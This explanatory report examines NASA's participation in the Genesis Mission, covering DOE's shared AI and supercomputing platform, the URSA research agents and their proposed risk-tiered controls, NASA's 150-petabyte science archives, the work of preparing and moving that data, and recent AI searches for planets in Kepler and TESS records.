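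Researchers could lose a lot of funding while the total barely changes, because much of a physics budget pays for things that are hard to cut at short notice. In slides from May, the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) put its high energy physics budget at $1.235 billion, with 35% going to research and the rest to running and building facilities. In a hypothetical case where DOE took 5% of that budget for something else and protected facilities and construction, research would lose about 14%.

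Scientists had worried about the longer term before these reports. Cho described fears that DOE would carve its new AI and fusion offices out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department said. DOE's fiscal 2027 request then proposed a 20% cut to Basic Energy Sciences, according to AIP.

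In an interview with Zhang in November 2026, Darío Gil disputed the reports that funds had been diverted. A few days later he told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as diversion. A physics group that wins a Genesis award is still doing physics, so DOE can reasonably say the money stays in research. But when the total is fixed, funding an AI project leaves less for other projects. Outsiders could work out how much money has moved if DOE published what each programme spent on Genesis and how it had planned to spend that money.

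A separate appropriation would ease the problem, but Congress has been reluctant. In its 2027 budget, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis, but did not request money for the programme by name. Both chambers rejected the request for the office. The Senate draft instead caps spending on Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, which would allow a substantial programme while limiting how much DOE could take from elsewhere in those offices.

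### Joining without a separate appropriation

NASA has not announced any appropriation of its own for Genesis. This is partly because it joined in July, after the White House had sent its 2027 budget request to Congress in April. The fiscal 2028 request is the first that could include the programme from the start. AIP reported that Kratsios and the White House budget director told science agencies in July to write the administration's research priorities into their 2028 requests.

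Until then, the simplest way for NASA to reach $100 million is to count some of the work it already pays for, such as maintaining archives, preparing data and training AI models, as its Genesis contribution. This would be cheap and quick, and it may give DOE's researchers data and expertise they did not have before. But it would add little to the research NASA would do without the programme.

NASA could also move money from other projects. Congress funds the agency through separate accounts, such as science, exploration and space technology, and limits how much NASA can transfer between them. The archive work would therefore compete for money mainly with other science, such as research grants or the operation of older spacecraft. If the House cut became law, a manager would have to justify funding an AI project over missions whose budgets were already being cut.

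DOE could reduce the cost by giving NASA computing time. NASA would still need people to choose the problems, prepare the data and check the results. Without dedicated funding, they would have to fit this in around their existing work.

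## The DOE computing platform NASA would use

Any computing time DOE gave NASA for Genesis work would probably come through the American Science and Security Platform, the shared system that the White House expects participating agencies to use. By the autumn of 2026, parts of the platform were available to DOE's laboratories and to teams that had won Genesis awards. DOE's public instructions did not cover how a NASA-run project could join.

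### The parts of the platform

The platform covers both open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. NASA's archive research would use the open side, the American Science Cloud. In a January webinar, the American Science Cloud (2026) team described it as an environment that supports tools from many laboratories but has no central servers of its own. DOE launched the cloud in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the Genesis order, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026).

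**Supercomputers** are the most mature part of the platform. Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley were all running before the programme began. Childers (2026) reported in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* that by May researchers could send jobs to the three centres through a common interface. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists several more machines, including Lux, Equinox, Solstice, Doudna and Discovery. When DOE first announced them, it expected Lux and Doudna in 2026 and Discovery in 2028.

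**Shared models** are available through the Model Access Gateway, a single service for using large language models. It also has a chat page and a basic tool for building agents. In September, American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations among the gateway's functions, but at the end of October its *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* described these three functions as "planned but not yet active". DOE is also working with the company Arcee to develop Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight science model that anyone will be able to download and run. DOE gave no release date when it described the project in August.

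**Curated data** are at an earlier stage. Childers listed a central register for DOE's datasets as available in May. DOE's April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, covers only data from DOE and its nuclear security agency. The team was still setting rules for who may use each dataset, under what licence, and how to trace its origin. In November Darío Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

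Agent tools already exist in several versions, and DOE's laboratories are building common software to run them across different machines. A working group on Genesis agents called memory "the most urgent platform need", according to July slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026). Without memory, an agent that spent last week discovering a faulty detector might have to repeat the work this week.

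**Links to instruments** exist at some DOE laboratories. According to Lee, researchers have been using the platform at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials. Quantum Zeitgeist's *President Launches Genesis Mission for AI Innovation* explains that Trump's order gave DOE 240 days, until 22 July, to review which laboratories had robotic equipment that AI could direct. NASA could use such links to test spacecraft materials, but they would be of little use for its archives.

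### How much computing power NASA would gain

DOE's largest machines are far faster than NASA's. NASA introduced Athena in January 2026 as its most powerful supercomputer, with a stated peak speed of just over 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second. Frontier's theoretical peak is about 2,000 petaflops, and Aurora's is similar. At peak speeds, 1% of Frontier's time would give NASA about as much computing as all of Athena.

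DOE's fastest machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, is mainly for nuclear weapons work, so NASA could not count on using it. According to DOE, El Capitan's smaller companion, Tuolumne, is for open science.

The practical gain would be smaller than these speeds suggest. Frontier gets most of its speed from graphics processors, and engineers often have to rewrite programs made for conventional processors before they run well on it. DOE recognises the problem and has made translating old simulation codes a topic in its research competition.

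NASA researchers can also apply for time on DOE's machines without Genesis. NASA engineers won time on Frontier through an older DOE programme open to outside researchers, and used it to simulate a Mars lander slowing its descent with rockets. Genesis would add more if it guaranteed NASA a share of the machines, or let researchers request data, models and computing time in one application.

Many jobs do not need a machine of this size. Training a large foundation model on decades of satellite images might need one, because thousands of processors have to work together on a single model. A detailed simulation of rocket exhaust hitting lunar soil might too. Running a trained model usually takes much less computing than training it.

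NASA's Kepler telescope, for example, recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour for four years. At four bytes each, those roughly 10 billion measurements would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A team could search them for planets on an ordinary computing cluster, and would need a supercomputer only for a much larger job, such as testing thousands of search methods on millions of simulated stars.

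### URSA, a group of research agents

Los Alamos National Laboratory developed URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent), one of the platform's working tools. It is a set of AI agents with different jobs, such as planning research, writing and running code, summarising scientific papers, searching the web and proposing hypotheses. A researcher gives URSA a broad objective, and the agents pass work to one another through several stages of the investigation.

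Researchers have used URSA to look for new materials and to design capsules for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a tiny fuel capsule until atoms inside it fuse. As with spacecraft, there are far more possible capsule designs than anyone could simulate in detail, so it helps if an agent can use the result of one simulation to choose a better design for the next.

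The Department of Energy says URSA has "been adapted into" the platform and that researchers are using it on the national challenges. The department does not give URSA's success rate or compare its designs with human experts' designs. Its account is good evidence that URSA works well enough for laboratories to use, but weak evidence that URSA speeds up research.

A NASA team would not have to use URSA. The working group recommended that the platform support many agent systems, including commercial ones, and that the controls on an agent depend on the risk of its task. It proposed four levels:

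| Level | Type of work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching literature, exploring data, help with coding | A log of the agent's actions, a spending cap, a list of permitted tools |
| 2 | Analysis or simulations with known tools but an uncertain path | A person reviews the plan and approves costly steps; the system saves checkpoints |
| 3 | Tested workflows that a team repeats | Fixed software versions, regular tests, signed outputs |
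| 4 | Physical, scarce, costly or regulated systems | A fixed procedure, minimal permissions, independent monitoring, a kill switch |

A search for planets in old data would probably be level 2. Letting an agent send commands to a spacecraft would presumably be level 4. The levels are recommendations, and DOE may adopt different rules.

### Following one NASA question through the platform

Suppose a NASA astronomer wants to check Kepler's records for planets that earlier searches missed. The steps below combine DOE's instructions to award teams with an example of how URSA might do the work. Neither agency appears to have published instructions for NASA users on the steps marked with an asterisk.

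1. **Getting access.\*** In September the cloud was open only to Phase I award teams with approval to use the gateway. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* tells the team's leader to complete a questionnaire, wait for approval, and then request an account and a project. Each member has to apply too. The project must already have a Genesis award, and NASA cannot lead one, so the astronomer would have to join a team led by, say, a university. NASA is also missing from the list of institutions whose logins the system accepts, so the astronomer would need a separate account.
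2. **Locating the data.\*** The platform's register would help the astronomer find DOE datasets, but Kepler's records are in a public NASA archive. The team could download them and copy them to a DOE machine. For 40 gigabytes this is easy. For a much larger collection, the agencies would have to agree on who stores the copy and keeps it up to date.
3. **Choosing a model.** The team would probably need two. A language model from the gateway could run URSA's agents, while a smaller model, trained on stars with known planets, could look for the dips in brightness that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. American Science Cloud's *MAG* page lists services for storing and fine-tuning such models.
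4. **Running it.** URSA's planning agent might propose removing each star's natural flickering, searching for repeated dips and discarding planets that astronomers already know. The astronomer would review this plan before the coding agent wrote and ran the program. If the team had an allocation of supercomputer time, it could send larger jobs to one of DOE's centres.
5. **Checking the output.\*** The working group recommends keeping a record of every serious run, with the plan, data, software versions, errors and human decisions. This might show, for example, that an agent had dropped every star with a gap in its data. An expert would then have to rule out other causes of the dips, such as two stars eclipsing each other. NASA has not said what checks it would require before accepting a result from the platform.
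6. **Returning the result.\*** The Department of Energy advises award teams to check with their institutions about export controls, security, inventions and copyright before they publish. The astronomer could then publish a paper and a list of candidate planets. It is less clear how the trained model and the record of the run would get back to NASA, or which agency would maintain them.

Once on an award team, the astronomer could follow the same instructions as everyone else for steps 3 and 4. The harder problems come at the beginning and end, when people, data and results have to move between the two agencies.

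Using NASA's own Science Cloud would raise a similar problem. NASA's *Requesting a Science Cloud Account* restricts it to projects NASA pays for with its own money. Outside collaborators can log in, but a university team could not use its DOE award to pay for computing there. To use both clouds, a joint project would therefore need money from both agencies or a new agreement.

### Whether DOE met the August deadline

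Trump's order tells the Energy Secretary to seek to demonstrate within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, that the platform can begin operating on at least one challenge. In February, Gil said that teams were on track to meet their upcoming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

DOE showed the platform at the July summit, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees. In the video, DOE promised that researchers could choose a model, generate a key and start work with "no waiting on procurement". Brian Spears, the programme's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." FedScoop did not report a result on any particular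 challenge.

DOE can reasonably argue that it met the deadline. Scientists at Fermilab, for instance, are building datasets on the American Science Cloud for the challenge on unifying physics. If early use by one team is enough, the platform probably qualified.

The case is weaker if the deadline required a working system that had helped solve part of a challenge. DOE does not appear to have announced that it met the requirement, and Gil did not mention it in his end-of-August newsletter. The cloud's home page still describes science teams using "early prototypes" and explains what the platform will do "once deployed" (American Science Cloud). Outsiders could settle the question if DOE published one complete example, with the challenge, the data, the run and the result.

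### Security, foreign researchers and ownership

The order requires DOE to vet the platform's users and to comply with laws on classified information, privacy and export controls. It also required a cybersecurity plan by the end of March, but DOE does not appear to have published a finished one. The Office of Science slides describe a DOE-wide group working on cybersecurity and user vetting. Gil said in February that DOE's teams were using AI to attack their own system and to defend it. Lawmakers had asked about agents with too much freedom and about adversaries reverse-engineering the programme's models, according to FedScoop.

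The platform also seems to have no single public rule on foreign researchers, and the computing centres have their own policies. At Argonne's centre, project leaders are responsible for approving their team's accounts and keeping approvals for foreign nationals up to date (ALCF, 2026). A NASA team would also have to follow NASA's rules. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China or Chinese-owned companies without special authorisation.

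Ownership is likely to depend on who does the work. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, universities and small businesses can generally keep the rights to inventions they make with federal research money, while the government gets a licence to use them. Anything federal employees write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States. So anyone could reuse a NASA astronomer's report on the Kepler search, while a university on the same team might patent a new search method.

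The order directs DOE to set clear policies on inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. US patent law requires a human inventor, so if URSA proposed a new material and a laboratory robot made it, the team would have to show that a person had contributed enough to count as its inventor in order to patent it.

### How well this fits NASA's open data

NASA's science policy generally requires missions to make their data public, and researchers around the world use the archives without asking permission. DOE's platform restricts access by project and by user. NASA can use the platform and still keep its archives open, because the original data stays public when a copy goes onto a restricted machine. Kepler's records would stay available to everyone, and the new list of candidate planets could be public too.

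It is harder to say whether the team could release the trained model. If the team trained it only on Kepler data, there would be little reason to keep it private. But if DOE combined NASA's data with its own restricted datasets, security officials might object to releasing the model. As Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won't eliminate data boundaries* (2026) argues, the same science agency can hold both public and restricted data, and the programme does not remove the restrictions.

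Other researchers also need to be able to check the work. An astronomer abroad could download the Kepler data but might not have access to the platform, the agents or the commercial language model behind them, which its developer might have withdrawn. Publishing the final search program would solve much of this problem, because others could run it without the agent that wrote it. Using an open-weight model would also help.

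NASA's engineering data need more protection. Detailed spacecraft designs are often subject to export controls, so NASA doesn't publish them. Berkeley's computing centre, NERSC, requires its approval for export-controlled software and technical data. For the space systems challenge, NASA would therefore have to choose machines where such data are allowed, and the fastest one available might not be suitable.

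## What NASA's 150 petabytes contain and how they become usable

DOE's July document singles out three areas for NASA's archive challenge, "Mining Decades of Space Mission Data for Discovery". They are space weather (eruptions and particles from the Sun that can damage satellites and power grids), Earth observation, and astrophysics.

Its list of methods includes agentic, physics-informed, generative and multimodal AI. Generative AI produces new material such as text, images or simulated data. Multimodal AI learns from several kinds of data at once, and matters most for combining archives. For example, a model could learn from pictures of the Sun and measurements of the solar wind near the Earth, and look for patterns that connect them. The other two entries, "specialized AI models" and "scientific AI workflows", could cover almost anything.

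The challenge text contains a small historical error, the claim that NASA's telescopes, orbiters, landers and satellites have returned data "for over seventy years". NASA opened on 1 October 1958, so it was 67 years old in July 2026. The first satellite of any country reached orbit only a year before NASA opened. Counting from NASA's predecessor, an aeronautics committee founded in 1915, would give more than 110 years. NASA's own press release repeats the seventy-year figure.

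The claim that "only a fraction has been truly examined" is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as examining. *Earth Science Data Systems Updates* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Earth science archive sends users about 600 terabytes a day, which adds up to more in a year than the whole archive holds. But many users download the same popular files, and a program that measures forest cover can process every image of a region without detecting anything else in it. The claim is probably true in the sense that scientists usually search data for what they set out to find.

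### What is in the archives

The 150-petabyte figure matches a count of the data in NASA's ten main science archives for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. The table gives the breakdown from *NASA Science Mission Directorate's FY2024 Science Data Repository Metrics Report* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy is NASA's chief science data officer.

| Field | Main archives | Petabytes in 2024 | Share | Petabytes expected by 2030 |
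|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | Earthdata, with 11 data centres behind it | 127.7 | 85% | 400 |
| Astrophysics | MAST, HEASARC and IRSA | 15.7 | 10% | 70 |
| Planetary science | Planetary Data System, Astromaterials Data System | 3.9 | 3% | 24 |
| The Sun and space physics | Solar Data Analysis Center, Space Physics Data Facility | 3.2 | 2% | 35 |
| Biology and physical sciences | Open Science Data Repository, Physical Sciences Informatics | 0.24 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
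| Aeronautics | Outside the count | No figure | – | – |

Most of the data comes from Earth science because satellites photograph and scan the same ground repeatedly. The astrophysics archives specialise by type of light. MAST holds data from telescopes such as Hubble and Kepler, HEASARC covers X-rays and gamma rays, and IRSA covers the infrared. The planetary archives hold data from orbiters and landers, as well as laboratory analyses of Moon rocks and meteorites. The solar archives hold pictures of the Sun and measurements of particles and magnetic fields in space.

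The biology archive took its present form in 2021, when NASA merged its GeneLab database with an older life sciences archive (*NASA Open Science Data Repository*, 2025). It is tiny by comparison, but small archives can be useful for AI. On 1 December NASA (2026) announced BridgeRNA, an open-source model trained on biological data. Planetary science also takes up little space, with about half of NASA's 54,532 science datasets but less than 3% of the volume. However, the fields count datasets differently, and astrophysics counts a whole mission as one.

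NASA and DOE describe the 150 petabytes as "aeronautics research and science data", but Murphy's count reaches 150.6 petabytes without any aeronautics. Either the aeronautics data are additional to the 150 petabytes, or NASA and DOE added the word "aeronautics" to a science-only figure. NASA does not appear to have published a separate total for aeronautics.

Some of that work may be stored in a different system. NASA slides list a 1,572-petabyte archive at its supercomputing facility, about ten times the size of the science archives, though this may be the archive's capacity rather than what it currently holds. NASA's supercomputers serve aeronautics, exploration and science, so the simulations run on them could be valuable for Genesis. But NASA has no systematic way of preserving simulation results, according to *NASA Science Mission Directorate's Strategy for Data Management and Computing*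 (Fox and Murphy, 2026). This is a problem for a challenge meant to connect simulations with observations.

NASA's archives also hold data that its own missions did not collect. Murphy's tables imply that about 18 to 28 petabytes came from other sources, depending on how much of this material NASA keeps in two places. According to NASA, Europe's Sentinel-1B radar satellite accounts for 6.4 petabytes, the most of any completed mission in the Earth science archive.

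### Which missions drive the growth

The figure of "more than 150 petabytes" was already out of date when NASA joined Genesis. The Earth science archive alone had reached 148.8 petabytes by September 2025, according to Scott. If the other fields grew at the rates Murphy gives, NASA's total was then about 175 petabytes. NASA also publishes a higher Earth science figure, 178.7 petabytes, which counts some data twice because NASA keeps copies both on its own servers and in the cloud.

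The largest single source of new data is NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and India launched in July 2025. Its main radar covers nearly all the Earth's land and ice twice every 12 days, and radar works at night and through cloud. Estimates of its output vary:

- Scott gives about 66 terabytes a day, or 24 petabytes a year.
- The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF satellite facility to manage massive NASA data surge* gives about 40 petabytes a year. The facility's largest existing source, Sentinel-1, provides two.
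- Newman (2026), in *Evolving Archive guidelines for the cloud*, gives 140 petabytes over the satellite's lifetime.

These estimates could all be reasonable if they assume different lifetimes or count different processed versions of the data. By any of them, NISAR will produce more data than NASA's astrophysics, planetary, solar and biology archives combined held in 2024.

Murphy attributes the growth in astrophysics data mainly to survey missions, which photograph large areas of sky instead of one target at a time. The most important is probably the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, whose camera captures about 100 times as much sky in one picture as Hubble's infrared camera. NASA has been developing an online workspace for its data.

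Murphy expects the total to reach 530 petabytes by 2030. At the 2024 rate of 31 petabytes a year, it would reach only about 340, so the forecast depends heavily on new missions. The solar archives would have to grow elevenfold, although they were adding less than half a petabyte a year. Delays or budget cuts could easily make the forecast too high.

### Why the data are hard to combine

NASA built its archives for different groups of scientists, who had good reasons to organise their data differently. A model that learns from several archives has to deal with all of these differences:

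- **Instruments** record different things. A solar telescope photographs the whole face of the Sun, while a probe measures the solar wind only at the point where it happens to be.
- **Units** vary. Astronomers may give a star's brightness in magnitudes, in janskys or as a count of photons.
- **Resolution** varies in space and time. One satellite may photograph a forest in 30-metre squares every 16 days, and another in one-kilometre squares every day.
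- **Coordinates** follow different conventions. Some maps of Mars count longitude eastwards and others westwards, so 90 degrees can mean opposite sides of the planet.
- **Calibration** changes as detectors age. If a camera becomes less sensitive to ultraviolet light, the Sun seems to fade in its pictures.
- **Gaps** are common. After part of Landsat 7's scanner failed in 2003, its images had missing stripes that covered about 22% of each scene.
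- **File formats** differ by field. Astronomers mostly use one called FITS, Earth scientists use HDF and netCDF, and space physicists often use CDF.

Changing a file format is usually easy. Problems that leave plausible but wrong numbers in the data are more serious, because an AI model may learn those numbers as if they were facts about nature.

### Aligning two satellites' views of a field

NASA has solved this problem for two similar groups of satellites. The Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 project combines images from the US Landsat satellites and Europe's Sentinel-2. Researchers have used it to track the growth of cities, according to NASA's *Old Missions, New Discoveries*.

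Suppose both satellites photograph the same 30-metre square in red light. Two-thirds of it is pale, dry soil and the rest is an asphalt road. The readings in this simplified example are invented, but the number scales are the ones the satellites really use, and the files have already been corrected for haze.

1. **Convert the numbers.** Both files use whole numbers to represent reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects. Landsat's file has 18,182 for the square. Multiplying by 0.0000275 and subtracting 0.2 gives a reflectance of 0.30. Sentinel-2's file has 5,000 for the soil and 2,000 for the road. Subtracting 1,000 and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.40 and 0.10.
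2. **Match the resolution.** Landsat covers the square with one pixel, while Sentinel-2 uses nine pixels of 10 metres each, six of soil and three of road. Their average is (6 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.10) ÷ 9 = 0.30, the same as Landsat's reading.
3. **Line up the images.** If the Sentinel-2 image is 10 metres out of place, towards the road, six of the nine pixels may show asphalt. The average then falls to 0.20, and the square looks a third darker although nothing on the ground has changed.
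4. **Correct for the cameras.** The two cameras measure slightly different ranges of red light and often view the ground from different angles, so the readings need small adjustments.
5. **Mark clouds and dates.** A cloud in one image makes the comparison useless. And if a farmer ploughs the field between the two passes, the difference is real and the model should keep it.

The first step, subtracting 1,000, applies only to Sentinel-2 files from late January 2022 onward. A program that ignored this change would wrongly show the whole planet brightening by 0.1 on the reflectance scale almost overnight.

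Landsat and Sentinel-2 data are easy to combine because both satellites measure reflected sunlight. NISAR's radar measures how the ground reflects radio waves, which depends on the ground's roughness and moisture. No formula converts one kind of measurement into the other, so a multimodal model would have to learn how they relate from many places that both kinds of satellite have observed.

### How far NASA has got with AI-ready data

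Preparing data for AI starts with calibration and cleaning, which missions already do for their main products. NASA's Earth scientists number these products by level. Level 0 is close to the raw signal, while Level 2 gives physical quantities such as surface temperature. Training can usually start from Level 2 data, but if a team later finds a calibration error, it has to reprocess the data and may have to retrain the model.

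Next, each dataset needs metadata, which describes what the numbers mean, where they came from and how far to trust them. Fox and Murphy found that NASA's science divisions apply metadata inconsistently, which leads to misinterpretation and wrong results. Writing metadata takes time and expertise, so they recommended tools that automate part of the work, along with minimum standards for all science data. They made these recommendations in April 2026, three months before NASA joined Genesis.

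Programs also need a way to find and request the data. An API lets a program ask an archive for data directly, and a DOI is a permanent identifier that lets other researchers find exactly the same dataset. Murphy's 2024 figures show how uneven the coverage is:

| Datasets | Total | With a DOI | With an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| On NASA's own servers | 30,378 | 40% | 42% |
| In the cloud | 24,154 | 51% | 75% |

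Some datasets appear in both rows. All Earth science datasets had an API, both on NASA's own servers and in the cloud. In planetary science, only about 5% of datasets on NASA's servers had one, compared with 60% of those in the cloud. An AI agent could therefore search most of NASA's data by volume but would have trouble with many of the smaller planetary collections.

Some models also need labelled examples, and the team has to set some data aside for testing. For satellite images, it should set aside whole regions or years, because two pictures of the same field a week apart are nearly identical, and one would be too easy a test for a model trained on the other. Murphy does not count how many of NASA's datasets have labels or standard test sets, although these counts would be good measures of progress.

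Finally, the files have to be quick to read. Many older formats suit a scientist who downloads a whole file. Newer formats divide the data into indexed chunks, so a program can fetch only the part of a continent's image that shows one lake. NASA has not done this for most historical datasets, according to Fox and Murphy. Newman says the practical difficulty is that NASA wants to serve both cloud users and people with older software without paying to keep the same data in two formats.

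The National Academies' *Executive Summary* of an earlier study had already called for tools that could compare different types of NASA observations and find patterns across a billion or more objects. NASA has made progress since then. It now has a search engine that covers data, documents and code from all its science divisions, and more than 4,000 scientists have completed its Open Science 101 course, which covers basic data management.

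Fox and Murphy call it impractical to bring every dataset up to the same standard, and NASA doesn't plan to. They propose service tiers, in which the most valuable datasets would get fast formats and full documentation, and the others would get only basic access. For Genesis, a public list of the datasets NASA will prepare first, with dates, would be more useful than the 150-petabyte total.

### Moving 150 petabytes

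Even well-prepared data may be in the wrong place. Suppose NASA sent its archives to a DOE laboratory over a link that carried a steady 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second:

150 petabytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.2 × 10^18 bits

1.2 × 10^18 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 12 million seconds, or about 139 days

NISAR would add about 9 petabytes in the meantime at Scott's rate. Real transfers also tend to be slower because links carry other traffic and computers have to open, copy and check each file.

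A Swiss project copied NASA data at about a quarter of the speed in the calculation above. Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputer fed with a vast trove of NASA data* (2026) reported in July that about 100 petabytes of NASA's climate and environmental data had reached a Swiss supercomputing centre. Researchers at the university ETH Zurich spent nearly a year copying some six billion files, according to Moutawakil (2026), in *Des chercheurs suisses sauvegardent 100 millions de giga-octets de données climatiques*. That is an average of roughly 25 gigabits per second. The researchers wanted to train AI models for weather and climate, and to protect the data in case US funding fell. So a foreign university has already put most of a NASA archive next to a supercomputer, which is much of what Genesis would require.

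The problem is mainly one of Earth science. At 100 gigabits per second, the 2024 volumes would take:

- about 118 days for Earth science
- about 15 days for astrophysics
- about a week for planetary science, the Sun and biology together

DOE could therefore fairly easily hold full copies of the data for two of the challenge's three main areas, space weather and astrophysics. For Earth observation, copying selected datasets or sending programs to where the data is stored makes more sense. A program may be only a few megabytes, and its result, such as a table of lake levels over 30 years, may be just as small.

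Cloud storage makes this possible for people without an account on a NASA supercomputer. NASA plans to have all its public long-term Earth data in Amazon's cloud by the end of 2026. A researcher can rent computers in the same Amazon region, run a program there and download only the results. By Murphy's figures, users accessed about 228 times as much Earth science data within the cloud in 2024 as they took out of it. The access figure includes visualisation tools, so some of this was people looking at maps, not running research programs.

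NASA also has to pay for cloud storage every month. Newman estimates that keeping NISAR's full 140 petabytes in standard Amazon storage would cost $3 million a month, excluding downloads. At that rate, the $100 million Isaacman estimated for Genesis would cover just under three years of storage. NASA has cut its Earth science storage costs by 40% to 60% by having Amazon move rarely used files to cheaper storage. Even so, Newman says NASA can't afford a second full copy of NISAR's data.

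A program running in Amazon's cloud uses Amazon's computers rather than DOE's, which is a drawback for Genesis. Fox and Murphy cite an estimate that modern AI applications need 5,000 to 10,000 times more computing power than NASA can deliver. They do not specify the applications, and many useful models need far less, but the estimate helps explain why NASA would want time on Frontier. To train a model on Frontier, NASA would have to copy the data to Oak Ridge or stream them there during training.

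NASA's solar scientists have already copied 1.8 petabytes, 57% of their data, to a NASA computing centre so that supercomputer users can access it. Sending the same data to Oak Ridge over the 100-gigabit link would take less than two days.

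## Searching old observations for new objects and events

Astronomers were already searching NASA's archives with AI before the agency joined the Genesis Mission. Three large searches for planets were published in the first four months of 2026. They show roughly what the archive challenge could produce, and how much work remains after an AI model lists candidates.

### How a search works

Some searches use a classifier to find a known type of object, such as a planet. Others use an anomaly detector to find anything unusual. Both kinds of search usually follow the same five steps.

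The examples below come from a search of data from TESS, a NASA satellite that has looked for planets across nearly the whole sky since 2018. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) searched the satellite's first-year brightness records of about 54 million stars.

1. **Represent each observation.** The team removed trends shared by many stars on the same detector, since these usually come from the telescope. A program then looked for the dips in brightness that a passing planet would cause. The team described each signal with 53 numbers, such as the star's temperature and how clearly the dip stood out from the noise.
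2. **Score it.** A classifier estimated the probability that each signal was a planet, a pair of stars eclipsing each other, or nothing of interest. It had learned from known examples and from artificial dips that the team added to real records. For faint stars the team had only 91 usable records of known candidates, so it added 8,517 artificial ones.
3. **Rank the candidates.** The team kept signals with a planet probability of at least 50%. Other teams sort the whole list by score and start at the top.
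4. **Rule out instrument faults.** TESS resets its steering wheels every two and a half days, which briefly disturbs its aim and can cause false dips. If many stars on one detector dim at the same times, the telescope is probably responsible. The team also compared images from during and outside each dip, to check that the right star had dimmed.
5. **Confirm with other data.** A planet's gravity pulls its star slightly back and forth. Another telescope can measure this movement, which gives the planet's mass. If the object is really a small star, it pulls much harder.

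An anomaly detector is harder to score because there are no examples of things that nobody has seen. Developers can train it to recognise ordinary objects, or start with a few unusual ones and correct its results as it runs.

### Why rare objects produce so many false alarms

Suppose an archive holds 100 million images, and 1,000 of them show something really odd. A detector catches 90% of the oddities and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other images:

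real finds = 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

false alarms = 99,999,000 × 0.001 = about 100,000

share of flags that are real = 900 ÷ 100,900 = about 0.9%

The detector classifies 99.9% of the ordinary images correctly, yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong, because the archive has 100,000 ordinary images for each odd one. Someone who spent ten seconds on each flag would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, to find the 900 real oddities among them, and would still miss the 100 that the detector did not flag.

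For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine ordinary images in a million. Adding another check is usually easier. A check that keeps 90% of the real objects and rejects 99% of the false alarms would leave 810 real objects and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be real.

This works only if the new check uses different information. Another AI model trained on the same pictures might make the same mistakes, while an image from a different telescope would not contain the same scratch or stray light.

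A team can also inspect only the highest-scoring images. This saves a lot of time, but the team doesn't know how many oddities it missed among the rest.

### Planets in Kepler and TESS data

NASA's best-known planet classifier is ExoMiner, which a team at the agency's Ames Research Center in California created in 2021. The original version validated 370 new planets in data from the Kepler telescope. Much as a human expert would, it evaluates the shape of the dip in a star's brightness, the position of the light source and the results of several other tests.

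Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025), in *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*, applied a newer version of ExoMiner to 147,568 unlabelled TESS signals and marked 7,330 as likely planets. Because TESS often records the same planet several times, these 7,330 signals came from 1,987 objects, all but 50 of which were already on astronomers' lists. Some news reports presented the signals as about 7,000 candidates.

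Besides the search by Roth's team, two more followed in early 2026. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) extended NASA's classifier to TESS's full images, which cover many more stars. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) used RAVEN, a system developed at the University of Warwick in Britain.

| Search | Items searched | Flagged by AI | Candidates after checks | Confirmed or validated |
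|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinho and colleagues | 151,616 signals | 2,831 scored above 0.5 | A ranked list for others to check | None |
| Lafarga and colleagues | 5.7 million signals from 1.8 million stars | 14,815 passed the noise filter | 2,170, more than 1,000 of them new | 143 validated by the team's statistics, 118 for the first time |
| Roth and colleagues | 83.7 million brightness records | About 50,000 | 11,554, of which 10,091 are new | One, by the team with a telescope in Chile |

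The last column mixes two standards of proof. Confirmation usually means that another telescope has measured the planet's mass. Validation means that a planet is much more likely than any other explanation of the dip, typically with a probability of at least 99%.

RAVEN compares the explanation that a planet caused the dips with eight alternatives, such as eclipsing stars in the background, and uses the lowest probability from the astrophysical comparisons as its overall score. Lafarga's team then measured the dips more precisely and reran the classifiers. The number of qualifying planets fell from 220 to 143, although the underlying observations were the same. The team sensibly counted only those that passed both times, but the drop shows how much a 99% score can depend on small changes in the input.

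ExoMiner's false-alarm rate looks much lower than the one in the calculation above. In an example from Martinho and colleagues, 56 of 1,000 signals come from planets. With a strict cut-off, the earlier ExoMiner++ would flag 47 signals, only two of them wrongly, and miss 11 from planets. But planets make up nearly 6% of these signals because another program has already discarded most of the data. NASA says the team wants ExoMiner itself to find the signals in the raw data. It would then have to process far more ordinary records for every planet.

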